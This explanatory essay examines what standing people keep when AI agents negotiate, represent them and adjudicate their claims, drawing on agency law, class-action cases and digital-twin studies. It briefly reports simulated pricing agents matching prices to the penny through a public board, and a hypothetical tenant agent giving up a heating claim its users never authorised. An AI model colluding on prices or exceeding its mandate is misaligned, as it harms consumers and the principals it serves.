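# Human standing in institutions run by AI agents: representation, conflicts of interest and the right to be heard

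## What it means to have standing before automated agents

In law, standing usually means the right to bring a case before a court. More broadly, a person has standing in an institution when those who run it must take what that person says into account. This broader sense has become a practical matter because of AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world, for example by sending offers or making payments. AI agents now bargain over prices on people's behalf, speak for them to companies, and help decide claims about them.

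Courts, claims departments and rental markets developed around people who could ask a clerk what was going on, or refuse to sign. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, predicts that some institutions will become hybrids of humans and AI, and that others, where agents are faster or cheaper, will become agent-only. Lawyers have long had rules for when one person may speak for another and for what a decision-maker owes people before ruling against them. They wrote those rules for human representatives and judges, and it is far from obvious how far they apply to AI agents.

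### Representing, negotiating, deciding

An AI representative is an AI agent that acts for a person or group towards others. Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco, has one named Fo that returns her online purchases and recently booked an appointment for her with her electric company. The returns got her $250 back and the booking saved her about 40 minutes, she said in CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*. Software that only helped Roszak word her own complaint would not be a representative. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of bargaining among several parties, distinguishes AI that advises or coaches a negotiator from AI to which the negotiator hands over control. Representation begins when the person hands over control and the other side starts hearing from the software instead.

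An AI agent can also negotiate, either for a person or against one. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards*, describes personal agents in the US that search their users' bank statements for forgotten or duplicate subscriptions, then negotiate with customer service to lower the bills. In France, Loupia adds, such an agent may sometimes negotiate with the operator's own AI. The other side may also refuse to deal with an agent. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, discusses CarEdge, which offers car buyers automated negotiation, and points out that a dealership able to shut out a buyer's agent can keep its advantage however good the agent is.

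A person can also be the subject of an automated system's decision. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) reports that health insurers use AI to deny care and that patients can use AI to fight the denials. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes the use of AI in claims review as growing. The insurer's system produces an answer about a patient who has not hired it and is not negotiating with it, and the patient has to live with that answer unless they can get it overturned.

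### "Agent" in law and "AI agent"

In law, an agent is a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes agency as one person's authority or capacity to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. The principal is the person for whom the agent acts. When a letting agent signs a lease for an owner, for example, the lease is between the owner and the tenant, and the agent is not a party to it. The mandate is what the principal has authorised the agent to do, including any limits.

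The agent's acts bind the principal, and in return the agent owes the principal a fiduciary duty of loyalty, as *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises the theory. A fiduciary has discretion over another's interests and a legal obligation to serve them loyally. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) gives the familiar examples of a personal lawyer, a surgeon and an investment manager. Their clients mostly can't check the work, so the law regulates the relationship. In an example from The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, an estate agent cannot act for both the seller, who wants the highest price, and the buyer, who wants the lowest.

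Calling an AI system an agent does not make it an agent in this sense. It has no legal personhood, so it cannot owe damages or lose a licence. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes this gap, along with the difficulty of holding a human founder liable for what autonomous software does. One proposal in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* would treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but not legal personhood. Another would grant them limited personhood so that they could enter contracts and answer for their conduct.

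AI agents can already commit the people who use them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, a subscription price that a personal AI agent negotiates binds the user as if the user had negotiated it, according to Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in August 2026, when Amazon tried to keep the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store. The agent does nothing without its user's instruction, so in the judges' view "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026, *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*). The case continues, and the reasoning fits a single shopping errand better than an agent that runs unattended for months. So a person can take on a principal's obligations without gaining a representative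 who owes them loyalty. Erickson argues that conversational agents should meet a fiduciary standard, a proposal for designers and lawmakers. Providers, the companies that build or operate AI agents, do not generally owe users that duty today.

### The tenants' case

Suppose a landlord lets 200 flats in one building, each to a different household, and all the leases end in June. The landlord uses a pricing agent to calculate the rent for each flat and send the renewal offers. A platform gives each household its own AI agent to answer them. The landlord pays the platform a fee for each renewal, and the households pay nothing. Under the lease, disputes over rent, repairs and deposits go to an automated adjudicator, an AI system that decides a dispute or in practice settles it. A separate company runs the adjudicator under a contract with the landlord.

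The previous winter the heating failed for three weeks on the top two floors, where 40 of the households live. In April the pricing agent asks the whole building for 8% more. By then 150 of the 200 households have switched on their agents. Those agents pool their answers, and the two sides reach a deal after one night of offers. Under the text of the deal, all 200 households pay 5% more instead of 8% and give up their claims over past repairs.

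Landlords already use software to set rents. When the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which makes such software, it treated the company as a party to coordinating rents alongside the landlords, as Candelon, Andres and Manchon recount. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from giving its models private, up-to-date figures from competing landlords or training them on leases still in force.

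People can occupy four positions around these systems. The 150 households with working agents are principals, and so is the landlord, which the pricing agent represents. Each household is also the landlord's counterparty, the other side of the bargain. A household becomes the subject of a decision when the adjudicator rules on its deposit. The 50 households without a working agent are absent persons, because the negotiation settles their interests although they take no part in it.

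The difference between a principal and a counterparty is easy to miss in a chat window. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, illustrate it with a used-car sale. The seller asks $15,000, tells her AI agent that she would accept no less than $12,000, and instructs it to keep that figure private. The buyer then asks the agent for the lowest price she would take. An agent that helps whoever is talking to it would answer "$12,000" and fail the seller, whom it works for. The tenants are in the buyer's position. When a household asks the pricing agent for the lowest possible rent, the agent may be friendly and fluent, but its job is to withhold the answer. The household can object to being lied to, but it can reasonably demand loyalty only from its own representative. It should want impartiality from the adjudicator.

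One family can hold all four positions at once. A top-floor family that has switched on its agent is that agent's principal and the landlord's counterparty in the rent talks. If it claims a refund for the three cold weeks, it becomes the subject of the adjudicator's decision. It is also an absent person, because the landlord and the adjudicator's operator negotiated the procedure for such claims without any tenant involved. Whether tenants have a voice in this building therefore depends on the process, since the same family may have plenty of say in the rent talks but none over the procedure that will decide its refund.

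It is not always clear who counts as an absent person. In one of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight profit-maximising AI agents set prices in a simulated market. They matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, even when they had no direct way to communicate. If neighbouring landlords' pricing agents behaved like that, the rents set in this building would affect what renters three streets away pay. It is hard to say whether those renters are absent persons or just people affected by a market price. The more directly a rule or an agreement fixes their rent, the stronger their claim to be absent persons.

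### Standing as a set of powers

For these tenants, standing means an enforceable power to receive notice, get a hearing, correct what others say in their name, contest a decision and get it changed. Notice comes first because people can't use the other powers if they don't know that anything is happening. The top-floor family would receive a message, before the deal takes effect, explaining that the 5% is in exchange for giving up the heating claim. At a hearing, the family could present its side to someone with authority over the outcome. It could then contest the result by demanding a review, and if it turned out to be right, it would get a refund or a reopened lease.

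Correction belongs on the list as a separate item because of AI representatives. People who speak for themselves can take back a clumsy sentence, but if the family's agent tells the landlord that the heating failure was "a minor inconvenience", the family has to find out about the sentence before it can withdraw it. The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of dispute resolution, has built a version of the power to correct into its AI Arbitrator. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes a process in which the parties submit their claims and evidence, then confirm that the system has summarised their submissions accurately before it analyses the claims.

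Standing before automated agents is broader than the right to sue. US federal courts, following the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, grant standing to a plaintiff who shows a concrete injury, a link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a ruling would remedy it. A tenant could meet that test and still have no way to be heard while the agents are exchanging offers. A tenant might also have standing without ever going to court, if the operator of the automated adjudicator must reopen a case on request and an outside body can enforce that duty.

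Having a human somewhere in the process does not give people standing either. The American Arbitration Association promises that "no case is decided solely by AI". According to Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026), its system extracts the issues, writes case summaries and drafts awards, and a human arbitrator then reviews the outcome for reasoning and accuracy. There is little experience to judge this by. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the litigation firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the tool covered only two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone and had not issued an award as of March 2026.

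How much of the work a human arbitrator can leave to software is in dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes open questions about how much automation century-old US arbitration law permits. A Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such overreliance without glaring errors such as invented facts. A tenant certainly couldn't detect it. An arbitrator who signs a hundred drafts in a morning gives the tenant no additional power. The check on the summary is worth more to a party than the arbitrator's mere presence, because the party can use it without depending on how carefully someone else reads.

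### A comment that can change nothing

Suppose the platform tries to be fair by opening a comment page after the night of bargaining, where each household has seven days to comment on the 5% deal. Software summarises the comments and sends the summary to the landlord. Nobody has to answer, and no comment, however well founded, can reopen the deal. A top-floor tenant writes two careful pages about the heating. She has had notice and a limited hearing, but she cannot contest the deal and has no remedy, so by the definition above she lacks standing.

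Arnstein (1969) reached a similar conclusion about American urban programmes of the 1960s. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens had over the result. Consultation is on the fourth rung and counts as a form of "tokenism", because people may speak but "lack the power to insure that their views will be heeded". At a meeting in New Haven, officials told 300 residents that by attending they were participating in planning. The officials then called for a show of hands on whether residents wanted a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

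Delib, a company that makes software for public consultations, disagrees. Its *Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation* argues that consultation is often a formal, even legally recognised way for citizens to hold governments to account. Delib has a commercial interest in this view, but one of Arnstein's own examples supports it. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents overcharged by local shops needed consumer education. The residents had no veto, but when they explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

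The Denver residents lacked standing because, on this account, they could have done nothing if the planners had ignored them. UK law shows a middle case. Public bodies there must follow the four Gunning principles when they consult, and one of these requires them to weigh the responses conscientiously before deciding. If a body doesn't, a court can quash the decision. Respondents therefore have real standing, though they can only force proper consideration, not choose the result. That seems the right threshold. Someone who gets a genuine hearing and loses on the merits still had standing, and the tenant with her two pages would have it too if the landlord had to answer them and a reviewer could undo the deal when the answer was bad.

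### Decisions that close the matter

In adjudication, someone with authority resolves a dispute between particular parties by applying rules to the facts they put forward. The adjudicator's ruling on a heating refund is an example. The pricing agent's demand for 8% more is not adjudication, because the household can in principle refuse it, even if it feels like a verdict.

The stakes of adjudication come from preclusion, the rule that those bound by a decision cannot contest the same matter again. In American law, claim preclusion bars the whole claim, including arguments that the losing side could have made but didn't. Issue preclusion is narrower and bars reopening a particular question that the parties actually contested and the decision had to settle. If a court rejects the top-floor family's refund claim, the family can't return with a new legal theory about the same three weeks. If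 the court rejected the claim because it found that the boiler was working by 10 January, the family may be unable to dispute that date in a later case over a child's illness. Courts commonly give arbitral awards a similar effect, but it is unsettled whether they would do the same for a ruling that no human arbitrator had made.

The 5% deal is a contract, and the surrender of the repair claims is one of its terms. For a household, the effect is nearly the same as losing those claims in a judgment, but the grounds for challenging it are different. People challenge a judgment by arguing that they had no fair chance to take part, whereas they can challenge a contract by arguing that neither they nor anyone with authority to act for them agreed to it. The 50 households that never switched on an agent would start with that argument, since they never authorized the platform's software to sign anything.

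## Authority to speak for someone

The other 150 households did switch on their agents, but that alone gave only weak permission to act for them. One couple on the tenth floor, for example, activated their agent in March and typed a single instruction, to keep the increase under 6%. The deal set the increase at 5% but also waived their claim over the three cold weeks, which their instruction had not mentioned.

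The agent may have had no permission to give up the claim, which is a question of authority. Or the couple might have refused to give it up if asked, which is a question of fidelity. Fidelity means that a representative's words match what the person would have said. A representative can easily have one without the other. A careless solicitor may have full authority to settle a client's case but badly misjudge what the client wants. A man's sister may know exactly what rent he would accept but have no authority to sign his lease.

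### How one person authorises another

American courts often turn to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under its definition, quoted in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), an agency relationship arises when a principal "manifests assent" to another person acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person consents. The principal must show assent through words or conduct. Control means that the principal can keep giving instructions after the work has begun.

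An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has asked and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. and sets a spending limit of $100. The agent may choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable lately. An agent who spends $150 exceeds that authority and owes the principal the extra $50.

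The law of authority already allows for some prediction. The agent has to work out what the principal would want, but only to fill gaps in a task the principal assigned. The couple's agent had weak grounds for giving up the heating claim, because their instruction was about price. Getting the increase down from 8% to 5% saves them roughly eleven days' rent over a year, and a refund of half the rent for three weeks without heating would be worth about the same, so a sensible human agent would have asked them before giving up the claim.

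The landlord might still hold the couple to the deal through apparent authority. This doctrine protects an outsider who reasonably believes that someone is authorised, if that belief traces back to something the principal did. If the couple had written to the landlord, "settle everything with our agent", a private limit on the agent's powers wouldn't help them. But an agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to be authorised. Suppose the landlord relied only on an "agent active" badge next to the couple's names. The platform designed that badge, and it is doubtful that the couple, by pressing "activate", told the landlord that the software may bargain away their legal claims.

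People can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards. Lawyers call this ratification, and it has the same effect as authority given from the start. Conduct can be enough. If the couple know about the surrendered claim and pay the new rent in July without protest, they have probably ratified the deal. Under the Restatement, they would have to ratify the whole deal, so they could not keep the lower rent and revive the claim. But ratification requires knowledge of the material facts. If the platform's message read "5% agreed, you saved 3 points" and left out the heating, their payment is weak evidence of ratification.

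### Software as its user's instrument

This doctrine assumes that the agent is a person, and software isn't one. Powell, writing on AI and legal personhood, notes that the Restatement treats computer programs as instrumentalities of whoever uses them. Even a clever program cannot give the consent that the Restatement's definition requires or repay the $50.

Treating software as an instrument makes its acts the user's own, so the user cannot disown them when convenient. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, told a passenger that he could claim a reduced fare that the airline's policy ruled out. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay.

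The rule is harder on a consumer. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A human assistant who overspent like that could owe the difference. When the assistant is software, the user bears the loss unless they can recover it from the provider.

Another approach is to treat the provider as the agent and the software as the provider's means of doing the job. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, gives the example of a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, whose software pitches a first-time author's book to hundreds of publishers. The company would be the author's legal agent and would take full responsibility for what the software did. The paper concludes that the software could not be a subagent, an agent's own helper. A subagent must answer personally to the principal and put the principal's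 interests ahead of those of the agent that hired it, whereas developers' instructions to an AI system override its users'.

The tenants' platform looks much like LitAI, in that the company offers to negotiate and the households accept. If a court saw it that way, the couple could ask the company to compensate them for the lost claim, just as they could ask a human agent who had exceeded their authority. If the court saw the platform as only a tool, the fault would be the couple's for setting it up badly. The first description seems to fit better, because the couple controlled almost nothing beyond an on switch and a text box. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers often use their terms of service to cap liability or send complaints to arbitration, so the couple might recover little even if they won the argument.

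### Contracts that no one read, and errors that someone made

The couple could not object that no human on either side looked at the terms if their state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Every state except New York has done so, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, as worded in the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, allows the two sides' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed. Ohio's version, reproduced by the legal database Trellis, also covers a person dealing directly with a program, so a tenant who clicks "accept" in the landlord's chat window, knowing that the click will complete the renewal, has a contract.

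Section 14 removes the need for a human reader, but ordinary law still determines the terms of the contract and whether a particular program was acting for a particular person. The drafters were mostly thinking of ordering systems that followed preset instructions. In their official comments, they describe an electronic agent as a tool, but add that AI might one day produce programs able to act autonomously, in which case courts could interpret the definition to reflect that ability.

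Section 10, the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made in an automated transaction with another party's electronic agent. This applies only if the agent gave the individual no chance to prevent or correct the error. On discovering it, the individual must also promptly notify the other party, take reasonable steps to return whatever was received in exchange, and not have used or benefited from it. The parties cannot contract out of this protection, as the District of Columbia's version on Justia states explicitly.

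A tenant who means to offer £1,050 and types £1,500 into the landlord's chat window could therefore undo the offer, if there was no confirmation screen and she acted quickly. The tenth-floor couple would struggle, because Section 10 covers errors that an individual makes, and it was their software that gave up the claim while dealing with the landlord's software. A court might read the section broadly enough to cover them. Otherwise they would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which might help them if the landlord had reason to know that something had gone wrong. Oddly, a tenant who uses an agent may have a weaker right to undo an error than a neighbour who does her own typing. The drafters probably never considered this, since they wrote for people dealing with machines and for machines dealing with each other, and gave little thought to consumers with machines of their own.

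### Delegates, trustees and imitators

Agency law settles when one person's act counts as another's. Political theory is more useful for working out what makes someone a good representative. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin began with two formal views. On the authorisation view, which she traced to Thomas Hobbes, a representative is anyone with permission to act in another's name. On the accountability view, a representative is someone who will have to answer to the people represented. Pitkin thought both views left out what a representative does between getting permission and having to answer for her actions. A member of parliament who was validly elected and will face another election meets both tests even if she ignores her voters for years in between.

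In Pitkin's own account, representing people means acting in their interest and in a way that responds to them. The people represented must be capable of judging for themselves and objecting. Their representative may sometimes go against their wishes, but then owes them a good explanation of how this serves their interests. The couple authorised the agent by pressing "activate", and they can hold it to account a little by switching it off or complaining to the company. But they have had no explanation so far of how losing the heating claim served their interests.

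People have long disagreed about how much a representative should defer to the people represented. A delegate follows their instructions, while a trustee uses judgment about what is good for them. Edmund Burke argued for trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that he owed them "not his industry only, but his judgment". He then supported freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, both unpopular in Bristol, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election there because he was going to lose. Pitkin thought both sides were partly right, because someone who only carries messages isn't doing much representing, and neither is someone who is never influenced by the voters' wishes.

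An AI agent can act as a delegate or a trustee. If the couple tell it to "accept up to 6%, and don't give up any claims", it is a delegate, and they can check its work against the instruction. If they ask for "the best deal overall", it is closer to a trustee, and they have to check whether the deal was good for them. An agent can also imitate the person it acts for, which is different from following instructions or using its own judgment. If the husband would have skimmed the draft and missed the surrendered claim, a perfect imitation of him would miss it too, though he would surely prefer an agent that noticed it.

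A person can even authorize an agent to speak for them in a way they wouldn't speak themselves. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier market in which AI agents traded people's belongings, one participant asked for an agent that haggled like an exasperated cowboy. He presumably doesn't talk that way, but the agent did so at his request.

### How well agents know the people they act for

An agent's fidelity to the person it represents matters most when its instructions don't cover a situation. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how faithfully an agent can represent someone after a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude about what they liked to read. Agents running on Claude then negotiated trades to find each person a book they would enjoy. Each participant and their agent also ranked the same ten books. After a five-minute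 chat, they agreed on which book ranked higher in 61% of pairs.

The typical agent correctly ordered about 27 of the 45 possible pairs of ten books, where guessing would get 22 or 23. An agent that misorders two books almost four times in ten isn't one to trust with a legal claim, though Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be. The agents did well once trading began. The market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented, and less because of how they bargained. The participants also worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and may have been better than most tenants at briefing it.

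Research on digital twins gives some support to the idea that agents simply need longer briefings. A digital twin is a model that receives a large record of one person's answers and predicts that person's answers to new questions. In a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, twins built from two-hour interviews scored 0.83 on questions from a long-running American social survey, and 0.86 when survey answers were added. Models given only demographic information scored 0.74. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports these figures along with a score of 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices about money. Bargaining over rent is arguably closer to the games than to the survey.

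These scores are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports both raw and relative accuracy for Twin-2K-500, a public dataset with more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. The twins were right 71.7% of the time, or 87.7% of the human benchmark. This implies that people matched their own earlier answers only about 82% of the time, and no representative should have to be more accurate than that.

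Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the people whose answers make up Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies and put the same questions to their digital twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. Each twin's answer was scored by how close it was to the person's own, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 would score 0.833.

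| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's own answers made it barely more accurate than giving it only details such as age, income and party. The extra answers did help it tell people apart, which is what the correlation measures, but a correlation of 0.2 is still weak. The twins' answers were also closer to those the same model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they were imitating.

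The errors were also systematic. Twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes and for people away from the political centre, and their answers correlated less with people's answers on political questions. They accepted algorithmic hiring more readily than the humans did, so a twin is a doubtful guide to whether a tenant would accept an automated adjudicator. They also behaved too rationally, which makes them worse imitations, though a tenant might want that trait in a trustee.

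Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, and much stronger models now exist. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. Work from the second half of 2026 is mixed. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests models on personality questionnaires and finds that many stay close to generic expectations about how people score, which can keep the average error low without describing any individual well. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) has more hopeful results. Replacing the raw survey transcript with a learned summary of the person raised a small model's exact matches from 57% to 62% in one round of the survey and from 56% to 63% in another. The evidence for that gain covers new people and new products in a pricing task, but not other kinds of question. So some of the loss comes from how models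 use a person's record. More information will help if it bears on the question, but 279 personality items probably reveal little about how someone feels about a broken boiler.

Perhaps a representative should be judged by results rather than by whether it matches a person answer by answer. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) defines good representation this way. It considers a procedure that turns what a group of people write into a decision, and compares the payoffs each person can expect from that decision with those they can expect when models replace one or more of the people. The smaller the gap, in the worst case over all the procedures under consideration, the better the representation. A model may therefore use different words from the person it represents, provided the differences don't affect what people get.

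They tested this on data from 2,290 people in the UK who had discussed divisive political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers replaced only the criticisms, using ones written by models. When the models had been trained on other participants' criticisms, the revised statement lost little or nothing in expected approval, whether they wrote for one member or the whole group. Untrained models did significantly worse. In one discussion of a wealth tax, a participant worried that a severe tax would drive the rich abroad. The larger trained model made the same point, while the smaller one wrote that the draft captured the nuances well.

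This is encouraging, especially as the models date from 2023, but another model estimated the approval and no participant confirmed it. Jarrett and colleagues also observed that their mediator disregards outlying criticisms. If a participant's objection would have been disregarded, the definition counts her as well represented even when a model writes something else in her place. By this measure, random letters would have represented the top-floor tenant perfectly on the platform's comment page, because no comment there could reopen the deal. Taking the worst case over many procedures guards against this in theory, but the experiment used just one. Jarrett and colleagues state that they built the models for simulation and do not advocate them as substitutes for human accountability.

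### The vote nobody asked for

Suppose a predictor that never errs casts a woman's ballot on election morning without asking her, for the candidate she was going to vote for that afternoon. The count is unchanged, but she has plainly lost her vote. With proxy voting in the UK, by contrast, the voter appoints someone to vote in her place. The law requires her to authorise the proxy, but no official can check that the proxy followed her wishes, because the ballot is secret.

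Someone might think this is just squeamishness about elections. The argument that accurate prediction is enough for representation is fairly simple:

1. The point of having a voice is to make decisions respond to what one wants.
2. A procedure that receives the same input gives the same result, whoever supplies the input.
3. AI systems can predict what people want accurately enough to supply it.

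If all three are true, an accurate predictor represents people whether or not they asked it to. This would be convenient, since most people take no part in most of the decisions that affect them. Actual proposals are more modest. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies personal twins as assistants or intermediaries for citizens, and *Habermolt* (2026) has people delegate deliberation to AI representatives. But as predictions improve, it will be harder to explain why a predictor should wait to be asked before representing someone.

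The best support for the first premise comes from medicine. When a patient is unconscious, relatives or other surrogates often have to decide as the patient would have decided. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 studies and found that surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. If software could predict those choices more accurately, it would be strange to ignore it out of respect for the patient's voice. However, the surrogate's authority comes from the patient's appointment or from the law, and the prediction only guides how the surrogate uses it. The tenth-floor couple, unlike an unconscious patient, can also be asked what they want.

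The problem with the first premise is that votes and agreements don't just report what someone wants; they also change what people owe one another. I may be certain that my neighbour would promise to water my plants, but until she does, she breaks no promise by leaving them dry. A defender of prediction could reply that the law sometimes doesn't require such an act. When someone dies without a will, for example, inheritance rules divide the estate roughly as most people would have wanted. But a legislature made those rules, and anyone who dislikes them can opt out by writing a will, whereas the woman at the polling station had no way to opt out.

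The second premise involves an unstated choice, because what a person "would say" depends on when and how someone asks. The couple say yes if asked whether they'd take 5% instead of 8%. They may say no if the question mentions the heating claim, and something else again after talking to the neighbours on the stairs. Even a perfect predictor needs to be told which of these conversations to predict, and whoever decides that has a great deal of power over the answer. A person who is present can reject the question, or ask what the landlord would give for the claim.

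The third premise is still far from true, as the twin studies show, and the errors are worst for people whose interests institutions already tend to miss. Predictors may well improve. But nobody can establish that a predictor is accurate about a population without asking at least some of its members, and good average accuracy doesn't show that it was right about this couple and this claim. A message asking whether they would trade the claim for a smaller increase would have taken them a minute to answer, and their reply would also have settled the question of authority.

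## When an absent person may be bound by a representative

The 50 households without a working agent never asked anyone to speak for them, so the 5% deal shouldn't bind them as a contract. A court, however, can sometimes bind people who never asked to be represented. In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of a large group, and the judgment binds the whole group, including people who never hired the lawyer or took part in the case.

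Suppose a top-floor tenant sued the landlord over the three cold weeks on behalf of all 40 households whose heating failed. If she lost, or settled for very little, her 39 neighbours might lose their claims too. For more than eighty years, American courts have been working out when this is fair. They start from the rule that a judgment binds only the parties to the case, meaning the people who sued and those the plaintiff named and served with papers.

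### Opposed interests

The leading case on the exception is *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an earlier lawsuit between other people could force a Black family out of their house in Chicago. Some 500 landowners in the area had agreed to keep Black people from buying, renting or occupying their land. The agreement was to take effect only if the owners of 95% of the street frontage signed it. In the earlier suit, one landowner had sued four people to enforce the agreement, on behalf of herself and other owners in her position. Both sides told the court that the owners of 95% of the frontage had signed, and disputed only whether the neighbourhood had changed too much for the agreement to stand. The court enforced it.

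When the Hansberrys moved in, neighbours sued to remove them. This time the trial court found that the owners of only about 54% of the frontage had signed the agreement. It still ruled against the family, holding that the earlier suit had settled whether enough owners had signed for everyone whose land the agreement covered. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Each signer had made and received the same promise, so any owner might want to enforce the agreement or to escape it. A landowner who sued to enforce it could not represent people who wanted to resist it. Neither could the four original defendants, because nobody had treated them as speaking for others, and as owners they might have had more to gain from keeping the agreement than from defeating it. The justices compared this kind of representation to a trial before a judge with a stake in the result.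 They did not rule on whether courts could enforce racist agreements at all, and the Court did not forbid such enforcement until 1948.

*Hansberry* allowed a class suit to bind absent members if the procedure "fairly insures the protection of the interests of absent parties". Rule 23(a)(4) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure now requires class representatives to "fairly and adequately protect the interests of the class", which lawyers call adequate representation. If a landlord offered all tenants lower rent in exchange for dropping their heating claims, a ground-floor tenant whose radiators worked all winter would struggle to represent tenants on the cold top floors adequately, because she would get the lower rent without giving up a claim of her own.

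### Notice, and a chance to leave

People can't object to a case they have never heard of. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), a New York bank had pooled 113 small trusts, worth nearly $3 million in total, into one investment fund. Every few years the bank asked a court to approve its accounts, and approval ended any right the beneficiaries had to challenge how it had managed their money in that period. The bank announced the proceeding in a local newspaper once a week for four weeks. The notice listed the trusts but not the beneficiaries.

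The Supreme Court called the newspaper notice little more than a feint. Notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to apprise interested parties" of the case and give them time to object. The justices asked whether someone who actually wanted to inform the absent person would have chosen this method. The bank had many beneficiaries' addresses on its books and regularly sent them their income, so it had to write to them. The newspaper was enough for beneficiaries whom the bank could not identify or find, or whose interests were remote.

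*Mullane* accepts that some letters won't arrive, as long as notice reaches most of the people who might object, because an objection that succeeds will help the rest too. This reasoning depends on the beneficiaries all wanting a well-run fund. If top-floor and ground-floor tenants want different things, letters that reach only the ground floor would do little to help the top floor.

In *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Shutts* (1985), the Court considered what else absent people need when they have money at stake. Phillips had held back part of the royalties it owed to landowners for natural gas, and they sued in Kansas for interest on the late payments. The class had 28,100 members, fewer than 1,000 of whom lived in Kansas, and the average claim was about $100. Each member had received a letter explaining that the judgment would bind anyone who didn't return a form opting out, and 3,400 people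 had returned the form.

Phillips, the defendant, argued for the absent landowners' rights because it feared that it might win and then face the same claims again from people over whom Kansas had no power. The Court held that Kansas could bind them. It said due process required notice, a chance to appear in person or through a lawyer, a chance to opt out and adequate representation, but did not require each class member to opt in.

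So the Court took silence as consent, at least to the Kansas court's authority. This consent is weak, because although some of the 28,100 presumably read the letter and decided to stay, others will have taken it for junk mail. Burch, a law professor, examines the theory in *Adequately Representing Groups* (2013) and describes the members as having consented only in "some amorphous way". The practical argument for opt-out is better. Hardly anyone will sue an oil company for $100, and many people who would take the money won't fill in a form to join a lawsuit. Requiring them to opt in would leave many of them out in order to protect a freedom to sue separately that they would hardly ever use.

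Opting out is most useful to people with large claims. A tenant claiming a £300 heating refund gains little from a right to hire her own lawyer. Cottreau (1998) argues for a strong right to opt out because it lets people with large claims leave a class lawyer they don't trust and sue for themselves, though it can't guarantee a fair settlement for those who remain.

### Conflicts inside a settlement

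Most class actions that survive the early stages end in a settlement, and in some the parties negotiate the settlement before the lawsuit is filed. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), a group of former asbestos manufacturers and a team of plaintiffs' lawyers negotiated a settlement, then filed it on the same day as the lawsuit. The class included people who were already ill and people who had been exposed to asbestos and might fall ill decades later. The settlement fixed what the companies would pay for each disease.

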